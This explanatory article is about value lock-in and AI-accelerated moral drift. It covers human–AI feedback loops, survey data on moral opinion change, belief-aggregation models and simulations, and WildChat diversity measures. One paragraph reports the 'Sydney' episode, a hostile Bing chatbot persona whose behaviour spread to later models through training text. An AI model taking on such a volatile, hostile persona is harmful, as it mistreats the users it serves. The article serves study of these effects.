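# Value lock-in and AI-accelerated moral drift: how feedback between AI and society could freeze or speed up moral change

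## Two opposite worries about AI and changing values

Value lock-in and AI-accelerated moral drift are two ways artificial intelligence might change how a society's moral views develop. Both depend on a feedback loop between people and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The models learn values from human writing and feedback, then influence the people whose writing and feedback later models will learn from. Some writers fear that this loop will freeze current values and block moral improvement, while others fear that it will change values faster than people can think the changes through.

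Opinion about what counts as a family has changed in many countries within living memory. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2021) uses the definition of a family to illustrate how a model can convey a norm. In the paper's sample exchange, the model defines a family as "a man and a woman who get married and have children", which leaves out single parents, same-sex couples, unmarried parents and couples without children.

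Suppose a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users relies on this definition when a teacher asks for a worksheet or a housing officer asks for a form. People then keep seeing the definition in classrooms and offices, and a view that was losing support persists. Now suppose the developer has trained the same chatbot to treat any household whose members care for one another as a family. Users in places where the question is still disputed would repeatedly see the newer definition. Many might adopt it without hearing an argument for it, and opinion could shift in a few years instead of a generation. A reader may welcome one of these outcomes and dislike the other, but both can happen through repeated exposure, without anyone giving a reason.

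### The human–AI feedback loop

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop with four steps: people write and rate, the model learns from them, the model advises them, and they change. They then write and rate again.

The writing includes web pages, books and forum posts, and the people who wrote it are not representative of humanity. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose developers gathered training text by following links from the discussion site Reddit. A 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. The rating is a separate step in which people compare a model's answers and mark which they prefer.

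A model learns in two main stages. In pretraining, it processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. In doing so, it picks up grammar, facts and the moral assumptions in the text. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and values through human or AI feedback, making the answers that raters prefer more likely. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that because the raters live in the present, their preferences carry today's moral blind spots. Every model also has a training cutoff, the date its training text ends. A chatbot may fetch newer pages through a search tool, but what it learned in training still stops at that date.

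Language models can exaggerate patterns in their training text as well as copy them. Weidinger and colleagues note that some systems always output the most probable next word. If 60% of the relevant text defined a family one way and 40% another, such a system could give the majority's definition every time. Choosing words with some randomness, as chatbots commonly do, weakens the effect.

The third step, advising, now extends well beyond factual questions. *ProgressGym* lists personal assistant, romantic partner, internet author and school educator among the roles of language models. In the fourth step, some users come to see a moral question differently. If conversations with chatbots didn't change people's views, models would still lag behind society or misrepresent it, but there would be no feedback loop that could change the views of a whole population.

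Qiu, He and colleagues add that users and developers tend not to notice this feedback loop. Users treat the chatbot as an outside source, although it learned partly from people like them. Developers treat users' preferences as independent evidence of what people want, although earlier models helped form those preferences. The same opinion can therefore pass between users and models several times and seem newly confirmed each time.

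Part of the feedback loop between AI and society can already be seen in a case that has little to do with morality. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users' posts of their conversations with it and newspaper articles about it entered the training text of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out Sydney-like behaviour in models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1. The episode is good evidence that one model's output can reach other models through human culture, but it is not evidence that anyone's values changed in the process.

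### Lock-in, change, progress and drift

Much of the literature on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in keeping with human intentions and values, never defines "value". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises this omission, which is especially harmful here because people on opposite political sides can describe the same event as "drift" or "progress". *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) defines values as what people find important in their lives, especially in ethical matters. This definition, taken from research on technology design, is a serviceable starting point.

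**Moral change** is any lasting shift in what a population judges right or wrong, whether or not the shift is good.

**Moral progress** is moral change for the better, by some stated standard. The usual example is the abolition of slavery. The idea of moral progress implies that a whole society can be morally mistaken, and Gabriel and Ghazavi acknowledge that some theories of ethics deny this.

**Value lock-in** is a state in which one set of values is dominant and very hard to change, even by good reasons or new evidence. Some definitions are stricter. The EA Forum entry *Value lock-in* reserves the term for a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". Qiu, He and colleagues require the values to be dominant and persistent, with rival beliefs marginal or gone. The choice of definition affects what evidence is needed, because a few years of data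 can show that alternatives are disappearing but can hardly show that they will never return.

**Moral drift** is moral change caused by something other than reasons people would accept on reflection. Possible causes include repetition, fashion, fear of standing out and the commercial aims of a chatbot's maker. The definition depends only on the cause of the change, so a population could drift into a better view by luck.

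### Speed and quality

The speed of a change in values can vary independently of the quality of the thinking behind it, but people who worry about drift often talk as though fast change were bad in itself. The table applies this distinction between speed and quality to the question of what counts as a family.

| | Driven by reasons people would accept on reflection | Driven by something else |
|---|---|---|
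| **Fast** (a few years) | People hear from families that the old definition left out, weigh the objections, and keep the new view | People take over a chatbot's default definition because they meet it everywhere |
| **Slow** (generations) | Courts, churches and households argue the matter through, and opinion follows the arguments | An old way of speaking dies out and the view behind it goes too, with hardly anyone arguing either side |

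Both cells on the right are moral drift, and the upper one is the accelerated kind that critics of AI have in mind. Value lock-in has no cell because the table sorts kinds of change, and a locked-in population has almost stopped changing. But a stable view is not necessarily locked in. A society may hold a view for centuries because the reasons for it remain stronger than the reasons against it, and would give it up if that changed.

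Polls taken some years apart can measure how fast values change. The quality of the change is much harder to measure because it depends on what people would accept if they thought the matter over, and most have not. A rapid shift in polled opinion is therefore weak evidence of drift unless researchers also know something about why people changed their views.

The philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes values by their quality. In a passage that Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes, he contrasts "narrow-minded, parochial, and unreflective" values with "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" ones. He holds that moral views improve mainly through reason, reflection, empathy and persuasion based on them. The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing MacAskill's book in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that expert deliberation has driven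 much value change so far. If Hanson is right, much past moral change may belong on the right-hand side of the table, and AI would be speeding up a process that began long before it.

### Where the two worries come from

The idea that technology can fix values in place predates chatbots. Gabriel and Ghazavi cite Langdon Winner, who wrote in 1980 that the low bridges of the New York planner Robert Moses limited the buses that could carry poorer and mostly non-white residents to public spaces. Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that designers can build a far richer set of values into an AI system than into a simpler artefact.

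Bender and colleagues gave an early name, "value-lock", to the worry that language models could freeze values. Social movements work partly by changing language, but a model trained on older text will keep reproducing the older, less inclusive understanding. They thought full retraining would cost too much for even large companies to do it often enough to keep up. That part of the argument is weaker now that developers release new models several times a year, though a new model may still be trained partly on old text. In the same year, Weidinger and colleagues added that a model that fixes the norms of one moment in place may not only fall behind society but also make those norms harder to change.

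MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) describes a more drastic route through artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities across most intellectual tasks. Such a system could copy itself exactly and never die, so a group that used it to gain power might enforce the group's values for as long as civilisation lasts. In a later essay for Forethought, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill considers it fairly likely that institutions enforced by such systems will emerge in the coming decades. Hanson replies that immortality does not keep values stable, since firms, cities and nations can outlive their members and their values still change a great deal. His objection applies to rule by an immortal power, but it largely doesn't apply to the worry of Bender and colleagues, because an outdated model in wide use could hold values in place without any ruler.

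Hanson is himself a main source of the opposite worry. He set it out in "Beware Cultural Drift", an essay that Overcoming Bias' *My Culture Posts* dates to 11 April 2024. In Overcoming Bias' *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he says that the world's cultures now change faster from within than they did centuries ago, vary less from one another, and face weaker selection against harmful norms. By drift he means movement away from what helps a culture survive, not from what its members would accept on reflection. He does not blame AI for the drift, and in Overcoming Bias' *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he suggests that market competition among AI systems might even end it.

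Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could drive changes in culture by generating and testing new cultural material far faster than people can, which would leave societies less time to develop "antibodies" against harmful ideas. Their forecast is about a culture in which AI produces and selects much of the material, and it rests more on reasoning about mechanisms than on measurement.

### Moving quickly, then stopping

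The two worries are compatible, because a population's values could drift and then freeze. MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which a glassblower can shape until it cools and sets. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) identifies this pattern, "early plasticity, later rigidity", as one of the contentious claims on which the argument of MacAskill's book rests.

The chatbot that redefines the family could produce the same sequence, with drift leading to something close to lock-in. In its first years, it would quickly move many people to a single way of describing a family, and other descriptions would grow rare in new writing. Later models would learn from that writing and mostly repeat the same description. Someone who wanted to reopen the question would then find few alternatives in what people or models write.

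Qiu, He and colleagues produced something like this in a simulation. They had 100 artificial agents, each a small language model with an opinion on a contested topic, consult an "authority" that summarised the agents' own opinions. On one topic, the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the agents began in two camps, but after 200 rounds their opinions fell within a narrow range. The researchers had instructed the agents how far to trust the authority, so the result shows that opinions can converge this way, but not how likely this is to happen among people.

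A similar idea appears in writing about institutions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, summarizes the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear as an effectively irreversible "systemic drift."

Both worries involve a loss of variety. Hanson lists it among the conditions that let bad norms spread uncorrected, and Qiu, He and colleagues use it as their observable sign of lock-in. When few alternative views survive in a population, people have little to check their own views against as those views change, and few others to adopt once they have settled.

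For the same reason, fixing one problem may worsen the other. Weidinger and colleagues recommend continually updating models with newer and broader text to keep pace with society. Some of that text will come from people who have been taking advice from the previous model.

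## How moral opinion changes without AI, and how fast

Judging whether AI is freezing or speeding up moral change requires knowing how fast opinion changed before chatbots. On most questions, opinion changes slowly. It has changed much faster on a few issues, above all gay rights, and did so before language models were in common use.

### Changing minds and changing generations

A population's views can change because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Sociologists call the second process cohort replacement, where a cohort is everyone born in the same span of years.

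In a hypothetical population of 100 adults, 40 support some reform. Over the next 20 years, 30 adults die and 30 young people come of age. Only 6 of the people who died supported the reform, but 18 of the newcomers do, so replacement adds 12 supporters. Among the 70 adults who live through the whole period, the number of supporters rises from 34 to 42, which adds another 8. Total support rises from 40% to 60%, with 12 points coming from replacement and 8 from people changing their minds. The 8 is a net figure, so it could reflect 15 people starting to support the reform and 7 turning against it.

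Replacement also has a maximum speed. In this example 1.5% of the adults leave each year, and the newcomers are 40 points more favourable than the people they replace, so replacement adds 0.6 points a year. Even if everyone who died had opposed the reform and every newcomer supported it, support would rise by only 1.5 points a year. For support to rise faster, some people must change their minds, or at least the answers they give.

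American attitudes to communist books in public libraries changed almost entirely through generational replacement. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* reports that 42% of Americans wanted to ban such books in 1972, including 55% of people born before 1928 but only 25% of those aged 26 or younger. Some 47 years later, about a quarter of the public favoured a ban, though opinion within each of those birth cohorts had hardly changed.

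### How rarely adults change their views for good

Panel surveys put the same questions to the same people repeatedly, so they can track individuals in a way that polls with a new sample each time cannot. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) analysed 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Each participant answered three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014.

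Three answers are the minimum for separating lasting change from passing change. If people update their views, the second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. If they have settled views and merely wobble around them, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. Kiley and Vaisey fitted the equation

third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

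where α is a constant, β measures how predictable people's answers are, and φ is the weight on the more recent answer. A φ of 0.5 points to settled views, and a φ near 1 points to lasting updates.

For 75 of the 183 questions, about 40%, they found no evidence of lasting change. For most questions, they estimate that under 1% of people made a lasting change in two years, and the figure never exceeded 5%. One example is whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 respondents, 257 switched answers between the first and second interviews. If all of them had been wavering at random, about 129 would have kept the new answer at the third interview. The actual number was 147, an excess of 18. That excess undercounts the people who really changed, because some of them would also be among the 129. Allowing for that gives about 37 people, under 2% of the sample.

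Changes of mind can matter even at such low rates. If 1% of adults changed their minds every two years, all in the same direction, opinion would shift by 20 points in 40 years, about as fast as replacement often moves it. Over a four-year panel, the shift would be only 2 points, which would be hard to detect.

*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) uses a different statistical method, which draws on all three answers instead of only predicting the last. Settled views were the better explanation in 71% of 536 comparisons and updating in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Cohort replacement also matters in longer records. *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout, 2022) examined 283 General Social Survey variables from 1972 to 2018 and found that differences between cohorts exceeded changes within them for 69%. Outside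 the United States, *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey, 2024) followed 56 questions in eight countries over about four decades. Most answers changed little, and views on homosexuality were the only consistent exception.

### Same-sex marriage as a fast case

Kiley and Vaisey found lasting changes of opinion among adults on all six of their questions about gay rights. American opinion on legalising marijuana also moved a long way in those years, but mainly because younger generations replaced older ones. Kiley and Vaisey attribute the difference to how prominent gay rights became and to the shift among political leaders, including President Obama.

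Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, split the trend into change within cohorts and cohort replacement, much as in the example of the 100 adults. The share of Americans who said sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. They attribute 27.2 percentage points of the rise to change within cohorts and 17.4 to replacement. The small remainder arises because their method fits straight lines to an uneven trend. Between 2002 and 2018, change within cohorts contributed 21.0 points and replacement 8.2.

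Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey give cohorts more weight on this issue. For the United States, a model that uses only people's birth years keeps about two-thirds of the explanatory power of one that also lets each cohort's views shift over time. But their measure includes standing differences between old and young as well as change over time, so it does not show how much of the trend comes from cohort replacement and how much from shifts within cohorts. Kranjac and Wagmiller's split is more useful for judging speed.

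Support for legal same-sex marriage has since begun to fall. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) puts it at 27% in 1996, 71% in 2022 and 2023, and 65% in May 2026. Among Republicans it fell from 55% in 2022 to 37%, while among Democrats it stayed at 87%. Generational replacement cannot explain the fall. It should have raised support, because 78% of adults under 35 support same-sex marriage, compared with 52% of those aged 55 and over (Gallup, 2026).

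Each poll has a margin of error of 4 points, so the margin on the difference between two polls is nearly 6 points, and a 6-point drop is only just outside it. But support has slipped in every poll since 2023. *Support for LGBTQ Rights in 2026* (2026), from PRRI, a separate survey organisation, also describes a dip in support for LGBTQ rights since 2022, though most Americans still favour same-sex marriage.

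Some moral opinions hardly change. Downey finds in *Sexual morality* that nearly all Americans have condemned extramarital sex for more than 50 years. The table compares these cases.

| Opinion among US adults | Period | Change | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extramarital sex is wrong (Downey) | More than 50 years | Barely any | About 0 |
| Ban communist books from public libraries (The Economist) | 47 years from 1972 | 42% to about 25% | −0.4 |
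| Same-sex relations are "not wrong at all" (Kranjac and Wagmiller) | 1973–1990 | 11.8% to 13.6% | +0.1 |
| Same-sex relations are "not wrong at all" (Kranjac and Wagmiller) | 1990–2018 | 13.6% to 58.3% | +1.6 |
| Same-sex marriage should be legal (Gallup) | 1996–2022 | 27% to 71% | +1.7 |
| Same-sex marriage should be legal (Gallup) | 2023–2026 | 71% to 65% | −2.0 |

Moral opinion can therefore keep shifting by nearly 2 points a year without AI, though it rarely does. The recent fall has been about as fast as the rise, but has lasted a much shorter time.

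### Which positions gain ground

*The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change* (Strimling et al., 2019) offers a theory of why some moral positions spread faster than others, based on the kinds of argument people find morally relevant. Liberals respond mainly to arguments about harm and fairness. Conservatives respond to those too, but give equal weight to authority, loyalty and purity. A fairness argument can therefore persuade anyone, unlike a purity argument, which persuades mostly conservatives. In a mathematical model from *Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2015), this imbalance moves the whole population towards the positions that fit the narrower, liberal set of values.

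In the 2019 paper, researchers tested the idea against 44 years of American polling on 74 issues (Stockholm University, *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*). For each issue, they measured how much more readily harm and fairness arguments support one position than its opposite. Liberals and conservatives largely agree about which arguments support which positions, so the measure does not simply record what people already believe. The theory predicts that the position with the advantage will gain support among both liberals and conservatives, and that larger advantages will produce faster gains. These predictions were highly accurate.

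Same-sex marriage has a large advantage because its supporters appeal to fairness, while its opponents appeal mostly to authority and purity. On euthanasia and banning pornography, both sides have strong arguments about harm or fairness, and opinion moves more slowly. Nautilus, a science magazine, also lists abortion rights among the slow-moving issues, which fits Hout's ranking of 283 variables by amount of change, where abortion came 237th.

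Later studies have tested the theory more widely. *Opinion Trends on Moral Issues in the United States* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) used polling on 98 issues from the United States and the United Kingdom, and explained the trends in both countries by the same kinds of argument. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered study, tested the theory on 33 issues in 94 societies. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) examined individual persuasion by giving 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. All three studies share authors with the original, so a test by an unconnected group would add a good deal.

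The causation may also run the other way, from changes in opinion to how people rate the arguments. Kranjac and Wagmiller describe how campaigners and the media recast gay rights from a question of religion and morality into one of civil rights. If the fairness argument became obvious only because that effort succeeded, then today's ratings partly reflect the outcome they are supposed to predict. The fall in support since 2023 also fits the theory poorly, though three years of decline are weak evidence compared with 44 years of polling.

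Strimling told Nautilus that good arguments move opinion only if people are discussing the question. His theory predicts which side will gain once an argument is under way, but not whether the argument will start, a question historians of slavery have long disputed.

### Was the abolition of slavery bound to happen?

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain abolished slavery because industrialisation was making it less profitable, and that abolitionists hastened the end of an institution already in decline. Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) persuaded most specialists that this economic explanation fails. But according to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), nearly every historian writing after Williams has had to ask whether slavery would have ended anyway, through economic change, the spread of Enlightenment ideas or some other force.

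Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) examines the timing of British abolitionism. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown asks why a group committed to ending Britain's slave trade formed in the late 1780s and not earlier, and broadly attributes this to the American Revolution and its aftermath. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him on its podcast, uses his work to argue against the idea that abolition was inevitable, since one would then expect several lasting movements against slavery. Slavery was fundamental to societies from classical Greece to Korea, and people in many of them questioned it, but a lasting movement against it arose only in eighteenth-century Britain.

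William MacAskill builds on Brown's research in *What We Owe the Future*. The journal review *William MacAskill, What We Owe the Future* explains that he judges an outcome's contingency by whether it would have happened anyway and, if so, how much later. He concludes that without the early abolitionists, slavery might never have ended. According to HistPhil, his premise that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable is close to the consensus among scholars of abolition.

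But the essay *What We Owe the Past* calls MacAskill's understanding of history "strangely naive" and uses his account of British abolition as its example. MacAskill also says little about revolts by enslaved people. In a passage that Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) quotes, he says he is interested in the parts of the story that are hard to explain, and that the causes of slave resistance are not mysterious. But if resistance was predictable and also helped to end slavery, leaving it out makes abolition look more dependent on chance than it was.

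The argument from a single movement is weaker because Britain used its power to spread abolition, so other industrialising societies never had the chance to reach it independently. The long record of slave societies without abolitionists is good evidence that agrarian societies did not tend towards abolition, but much weaker evidence about industrial ones. The case that the timing of abolition was contingent is therefore strong, while the claim that slavery might have lasted indefinitely remains a reasonable conjecture.

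### What an acceleration or a freeze would look like

Polls would take years to confirm that moral change had accelerated. If support for some position began to rise by 3.4 points a year, twice the pace of same-sex marriage, polls with a 4-point margin of error would need about four years to distinguish the two rates. Changes over a single year can mislead. In Gallup's series, support for same-sex marriage jumped from 44% in May 2010 to 53% in May 2011, then fell to 48% that December. A jump may also mean only that people have started to voice opinions they had kept to themselves.

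Rapid change on many issues would be stronger evidence of AI influence than rapid change on one. Kiley and Vaisey argue that public attention is scarce, so only a few opinions at a time can change as fast as those on gay rights did. Dozens of unrelated moral opinions changing that fast at once would be unprecedented in the American surveys. If adults were changing their minds, opinion would shift within every cohort, but if chatbots mainly influenced teenagers, the change would look like cohort replacement, with each year's new adults holding views unusually far from their elders'.

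Researchers would need panel data to confirm that the changes last, but Kiley and Vaisey's method misses any shift that moves everyone in the same direction, because the constant in their equation absorbs it. A widely used chatbot might cause such a shift. Researchers would therefore also need to track average opinion and compare people who use chatbots heavily with similar people who do not.

A freeze is harder to detect, because most opinions barely move anyway, and a flat trend can hide changes that cancel out. Acceptance of same-sex relations hardly rose between 1973 and 1991, but Kranjac and Wagmiller found that the replacement of older cohorts by younger ones added 4.8 points while change within cohorts subtracted 4.6. A better sign of a freeze would be that young adults stop differing from their elders on questions that used to divide the generations. By that test, American opinion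 on same-sex marriage is not frozen, because the youngest and oldest groups were 26 points apart in 2026.

A gap in moral opinion could disappear without value lock-in. In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, and three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Polls alone cannot distinguish this kind of consensus from value lock-in.

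## How the loop could freeze beliefs

Value lock-in could arise if people keep mistaking their own opinions, repeated back to them by a chatbot, for new evidence. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu and colleagues model this idea mathematically and look for signs of it in a simulation and in records of chatbot use. The model concerns a factual question, so applying it to moral views requires further argument.

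### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a group of people want to estimate what share of a country's households are married couples with children. Each week, everyone surveys a few streets and gets a figure that is right on average but off by a random amount. Someone who averages only her own figures will get steadily closer to the true share. In the model, this average is her private estimate. Its precision, a measure of how much evidence supports it, grows by one unit with each new figure.

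People also consult a chatbot, so each person has a second belief, the aggregate belief, which combines the private estimate with the chatbot's answer. The chatbot has an aggregate belief too, and learns from the aggregate beliefs that people report, because nobody else can see a private estimate. In each round, every participant applies the same rule:

new precision = own private precision + trust × precision claimed by the other party

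The new aggregate belief is an average of the private estimate and the other party's belief, weighted by the two amounts on the right. A trust of 1 means accepting the other party's claimed precision in full, while a trust of 0.1 means treating it as having a tenth of the evidence it claims.

The rule is correct for combining two independent bodies of evidence, but here they overlap. Suppose a person has 10 observations and consults a chatbot that she fully trusts and that learns only from her. The chatbot adopts her estimate with a precision of 10. When she consults it, she adds its 10 to her own 10 and claims a precision of 20. The chatbot learns that figure, and at the next consultation she adds its 20 to her original 10 and claims 30. Her estimate hasn't changed and she has seen nothing new, but an observation that contradicts her will now count for about a third as much as it should.

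Language models make this mistake even when their instructions say which reports are copies. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to answer yes-or-no questions from sets of reports, some new and others repetitions of earlier ones. Eight repetitions shifted the models' answers by about one unit of log-odds, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 73%. Extra training that penalised any response to repetitions cut this shift by about 90%, and the models still responded to new evidence. This training requires a record of where each report came from. Huang and colleagues supplied one for their artificial reports, but web text and user ratings rarely come with one.

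### The threshold

Whether double counting does lasting damage depends on how much weight comes back to a person each time around the feedback loop. Suppose there are N participants: one chatbot and N − 1 users who do not talk to one another. The chatbot's trust in each user's belief is λ1, and each user's trust in the chatbot's belief is λ2.

If every user reports a belief with precision q, the chatbot credits each report with λ1q, which makes (N − 1)λ1q in total. Each user then credits the chatbot with a fraction λ2 of that total. The weight that returns equals the weight that the user sent when

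(N − 1)λ1λ2 = 1

Below this threshold, the echo of any belief fades with each trip. Above it, the echo grows until it swamps new observations.

With 101 participants and a trust of 0.1 on both sides, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If both trust levels rise to 0.11, the product becomes 1.21, so each belief comes back with 21% more weight. The group can cross the threshold even when users and the chatbot each discount the other's claims by 89%.

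Qiu and colleagues prove that the aggregate beliefs converge to the truth with probability zero above the threshold and probability one at or below it. The published theorem uses the symbol for the private estimate instead of the aggregate belief. This must be a slip, because the private estimate is a plain average of someone's own observations, which approaches the truth whatever the chatbot does. The proof in the paper's appendix concerns the aggregate belief.

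The researchers simulated the model 15 times at each of three values of (N − 1)λ1λ2, and the results matched the theorem's predictions. At 0.9 the group's belief approached the truth, and at 1.0 it did so with too much confidence. At 1.1 every run settled on a false value. The appendix extends the result to users who trust the chatbot to different degrees, and to trust that changes slowly, as long as the total weight that returns stays above the threshold.

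### Why early errors persist

The example of a person who cites herself shows why the beliefs stop moving. Each week she averages all her observations so far, then adds last week's conclusion with weight r, as if it were someone else's. That conclusion already included the one from the week before, and so on back to the start.

If r is below 1, the old citations fade, and in the long run all her observations carry equal weight, except for a few recent ones that still carry less. She reaches the right answer but is too sure of it. At r = 0.5, for example, she claims about twice as much evidence as she has.

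If r is above 1, each citation magnifies the one before, and the first observation gains most because every later conclusion contains it. Its share of the total weight settles at (r − 1)/r. At r = 1.1, the first observation permanently keeps about 9% of the weight and the first ten keep about 61%, while the hundredth gets less than 0.001%.

| Weight r on last week's belief | Long-run share of the first observation | Long-run share of the first ten | Accuracy equals a plain average of |
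|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | All observations, however many |
| 1.01 | 1% | 9% | 201 observations |
| 1.1 | 9% | 61% | 21 observations |
| 1.5 | 33% | 98% | 5 observations |

At r = 1.1, she could survey streets for the rest of her life and know no more than someone who stopped after 21 observations, yet she would grow more certain every week. The freeze lasts only as long as the excess trust does. If r later fell to 0.9, the inflated weight of her old belief would shrink by a tenth each week, and new observations would eventually outweigh it.

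### How wrong would the frozen belief be?

A belief with zero probability of reaching the exact true value can still come very close to it. In the group of 101 with trust of 0.11 on both sides, each early round pools the evidence of 100 people, so the frozen estimate is as accurate as a plain average of more than a thousand observations. That would be a good estimate of the share of households with married parents.

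The freeze does more harm when early participants share an error that later ones could have corrected. If the first users all lived in suburbs where most adults were married, and city dwellers joined a year later, the suburban figure would keep nearly all the weight. This is a realistic danger because early users of a new technology are seldom typical of the population.

How easily real groups could cross the threshold depends on whether the chatbot adds up its users' evidence or averages it. In the model it adds, so a larger group needs less trust to cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust may shrink as groups grow, since a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a conversation with five friends. If the chatbot instead averaged the evidence, giving each user a trust of 1/(N − 1) so that the weights summed to one, the threshold would be λ2 = 1 for a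 group of any size, and people would have to trust the chatbot more than their own evidence to cross it. A chatbot tailored to a single user has a similarly demanding threshold, λ1λ2 = 1.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study a rival model in which trust weights always sum to one. Each person starts with a single piece of private information, then repeatedly averages the beliefs of those they listen to with the output of an AI system that learns from the population's beliefs. The model does not include confidence, so confidence cannot spiral upwards. The group always reaches a common belief, which the researchers compare with a benchmark, the plain average of everyone's starting information.

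In this model, feedback distorts the group's beliefs by changing how much weight each person's information gets. A majority whose members listen mostly to one another already has too much influence, and an AI system trained mainly on the majority's beliefs increases that influence. But an AI system can also bring the group closer to the benchmark, and systems trained on particular communities or topics do so reliably. The effect also depends on how quickly the system updates.

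The two models differ on whether feedback must spoil a group's judgement because they rest on different assumptions about how agreement affects confidence. In the model of Qiu and colleagues, hearing a view again makes people more confident in it, without limit. The model of Acemoglu and colleagues leaves this effect out. Experiments could measure the effect by having a chatbot repeat people's own earlier opinions back to them, then testing how much harder it is to change their minds.

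### A simulation that drifts before it freezes

The simulation with 100 language-model agents covered three topics besides Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy: population decline, the quality of public debate since Donald Trump's first election, and *Citizens United*, a Supreme Court ruling on campaign spending. The researchers took all four from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. A larger model rated each agent's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end. On each topic the agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9, and Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern across eight runs.

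The mathematical model does not predict this movement towards the extremes. The average opinion of Ginsburg started near 0.5, so a group that froze on its early evidence should have stayed near the middle. Instead, the average rose to about 0.9 and then stopped moving. The run therefore illustrates both worries about AI, because opinion shifted a lot and then froze.

The instructions probably account for part of the shift. Each agent had to state its belief in under ten words, could not call the issue complex, and had to take an "unambiguous stance". These rules make a middle position hard to keep. In an earlier version of the simulation, only the authority was a language model. The agents followed simple rules, and each held a probability that Barack Obama was a good president. The average still moved from 0.5 to 0.89, which suggests another cause. The authority may have had its own bias,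 or the agents' updating rule may have magnified small differences.

Qiu and colleagues also tried a design, which they later abandoned, that produced lock-in for a different reason. Simulated users talked to a tutor and then edited a shared list, which the tutor could read. The list was limited to 100 statements, so low-ranked ones dropped off the end. In two of three runs, a single topic took over the list: research integrity in one and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other. When the researchers removed the length limit, the lock-in disappeared, although users and tutor were still learning from each other. In this design, then, feedback caused lock-in only when space for alternatives was limited.

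Groups of language models may also converge more readily than groups of people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which networks of participants revised stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups that mixed people and AI kept a better balance of diversity and creativity. The agents in the lock-in simulation received no new evidence after they converged, so the simulation shows agreement forming but does not test whether that agreement would resist a good reason to change.

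### Looking for the loop in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues studied real users through WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ChatGPT models and people who got free access in return for sharing their chats. The version they used has 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated requests, extracted the concepts from the rest, and focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

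Their main measure, lineage diversity, depends on how closely related these concepts are. A clustering program arranged all the concepts in a tree, with specific ideas at the tips and broad subjects near the root. For any two concepts that users mention, one can find the smallest branch that contains both. The measure is

diversity = 1 − log(average of tree size ÷ branch size) ÷ log(tree size)

Consider a tree of a million concepts. If every pair of mentions has only the whole tree in common, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and diversity is 1. If every pair shares a branch of 1,000 concepts, the ratio is 1,000 and diversity is 0.5. If all the mentions are of the same concept, diversity is 0.

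The researchers predicted that diversity would fall over time, and faster whenever a new version of a GPT model replaced an old one. They tested the second prediction with a regression kink design, which fits one curve to the data before the switch and another to the data after it, then checks whether the slope changes at that date. The reasoning is that most other influences change gradually, so they should not bend the curve on the exact day of an update.

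| What the researchers tested | Main measure | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trend over the year, GPT-4 | Fell | Broadly agree |
| Trend over the year, GPT-3.5 | Rose | Mixed |
| Switch to GPT-4-0125 | Bent downwards | Broadly agree |
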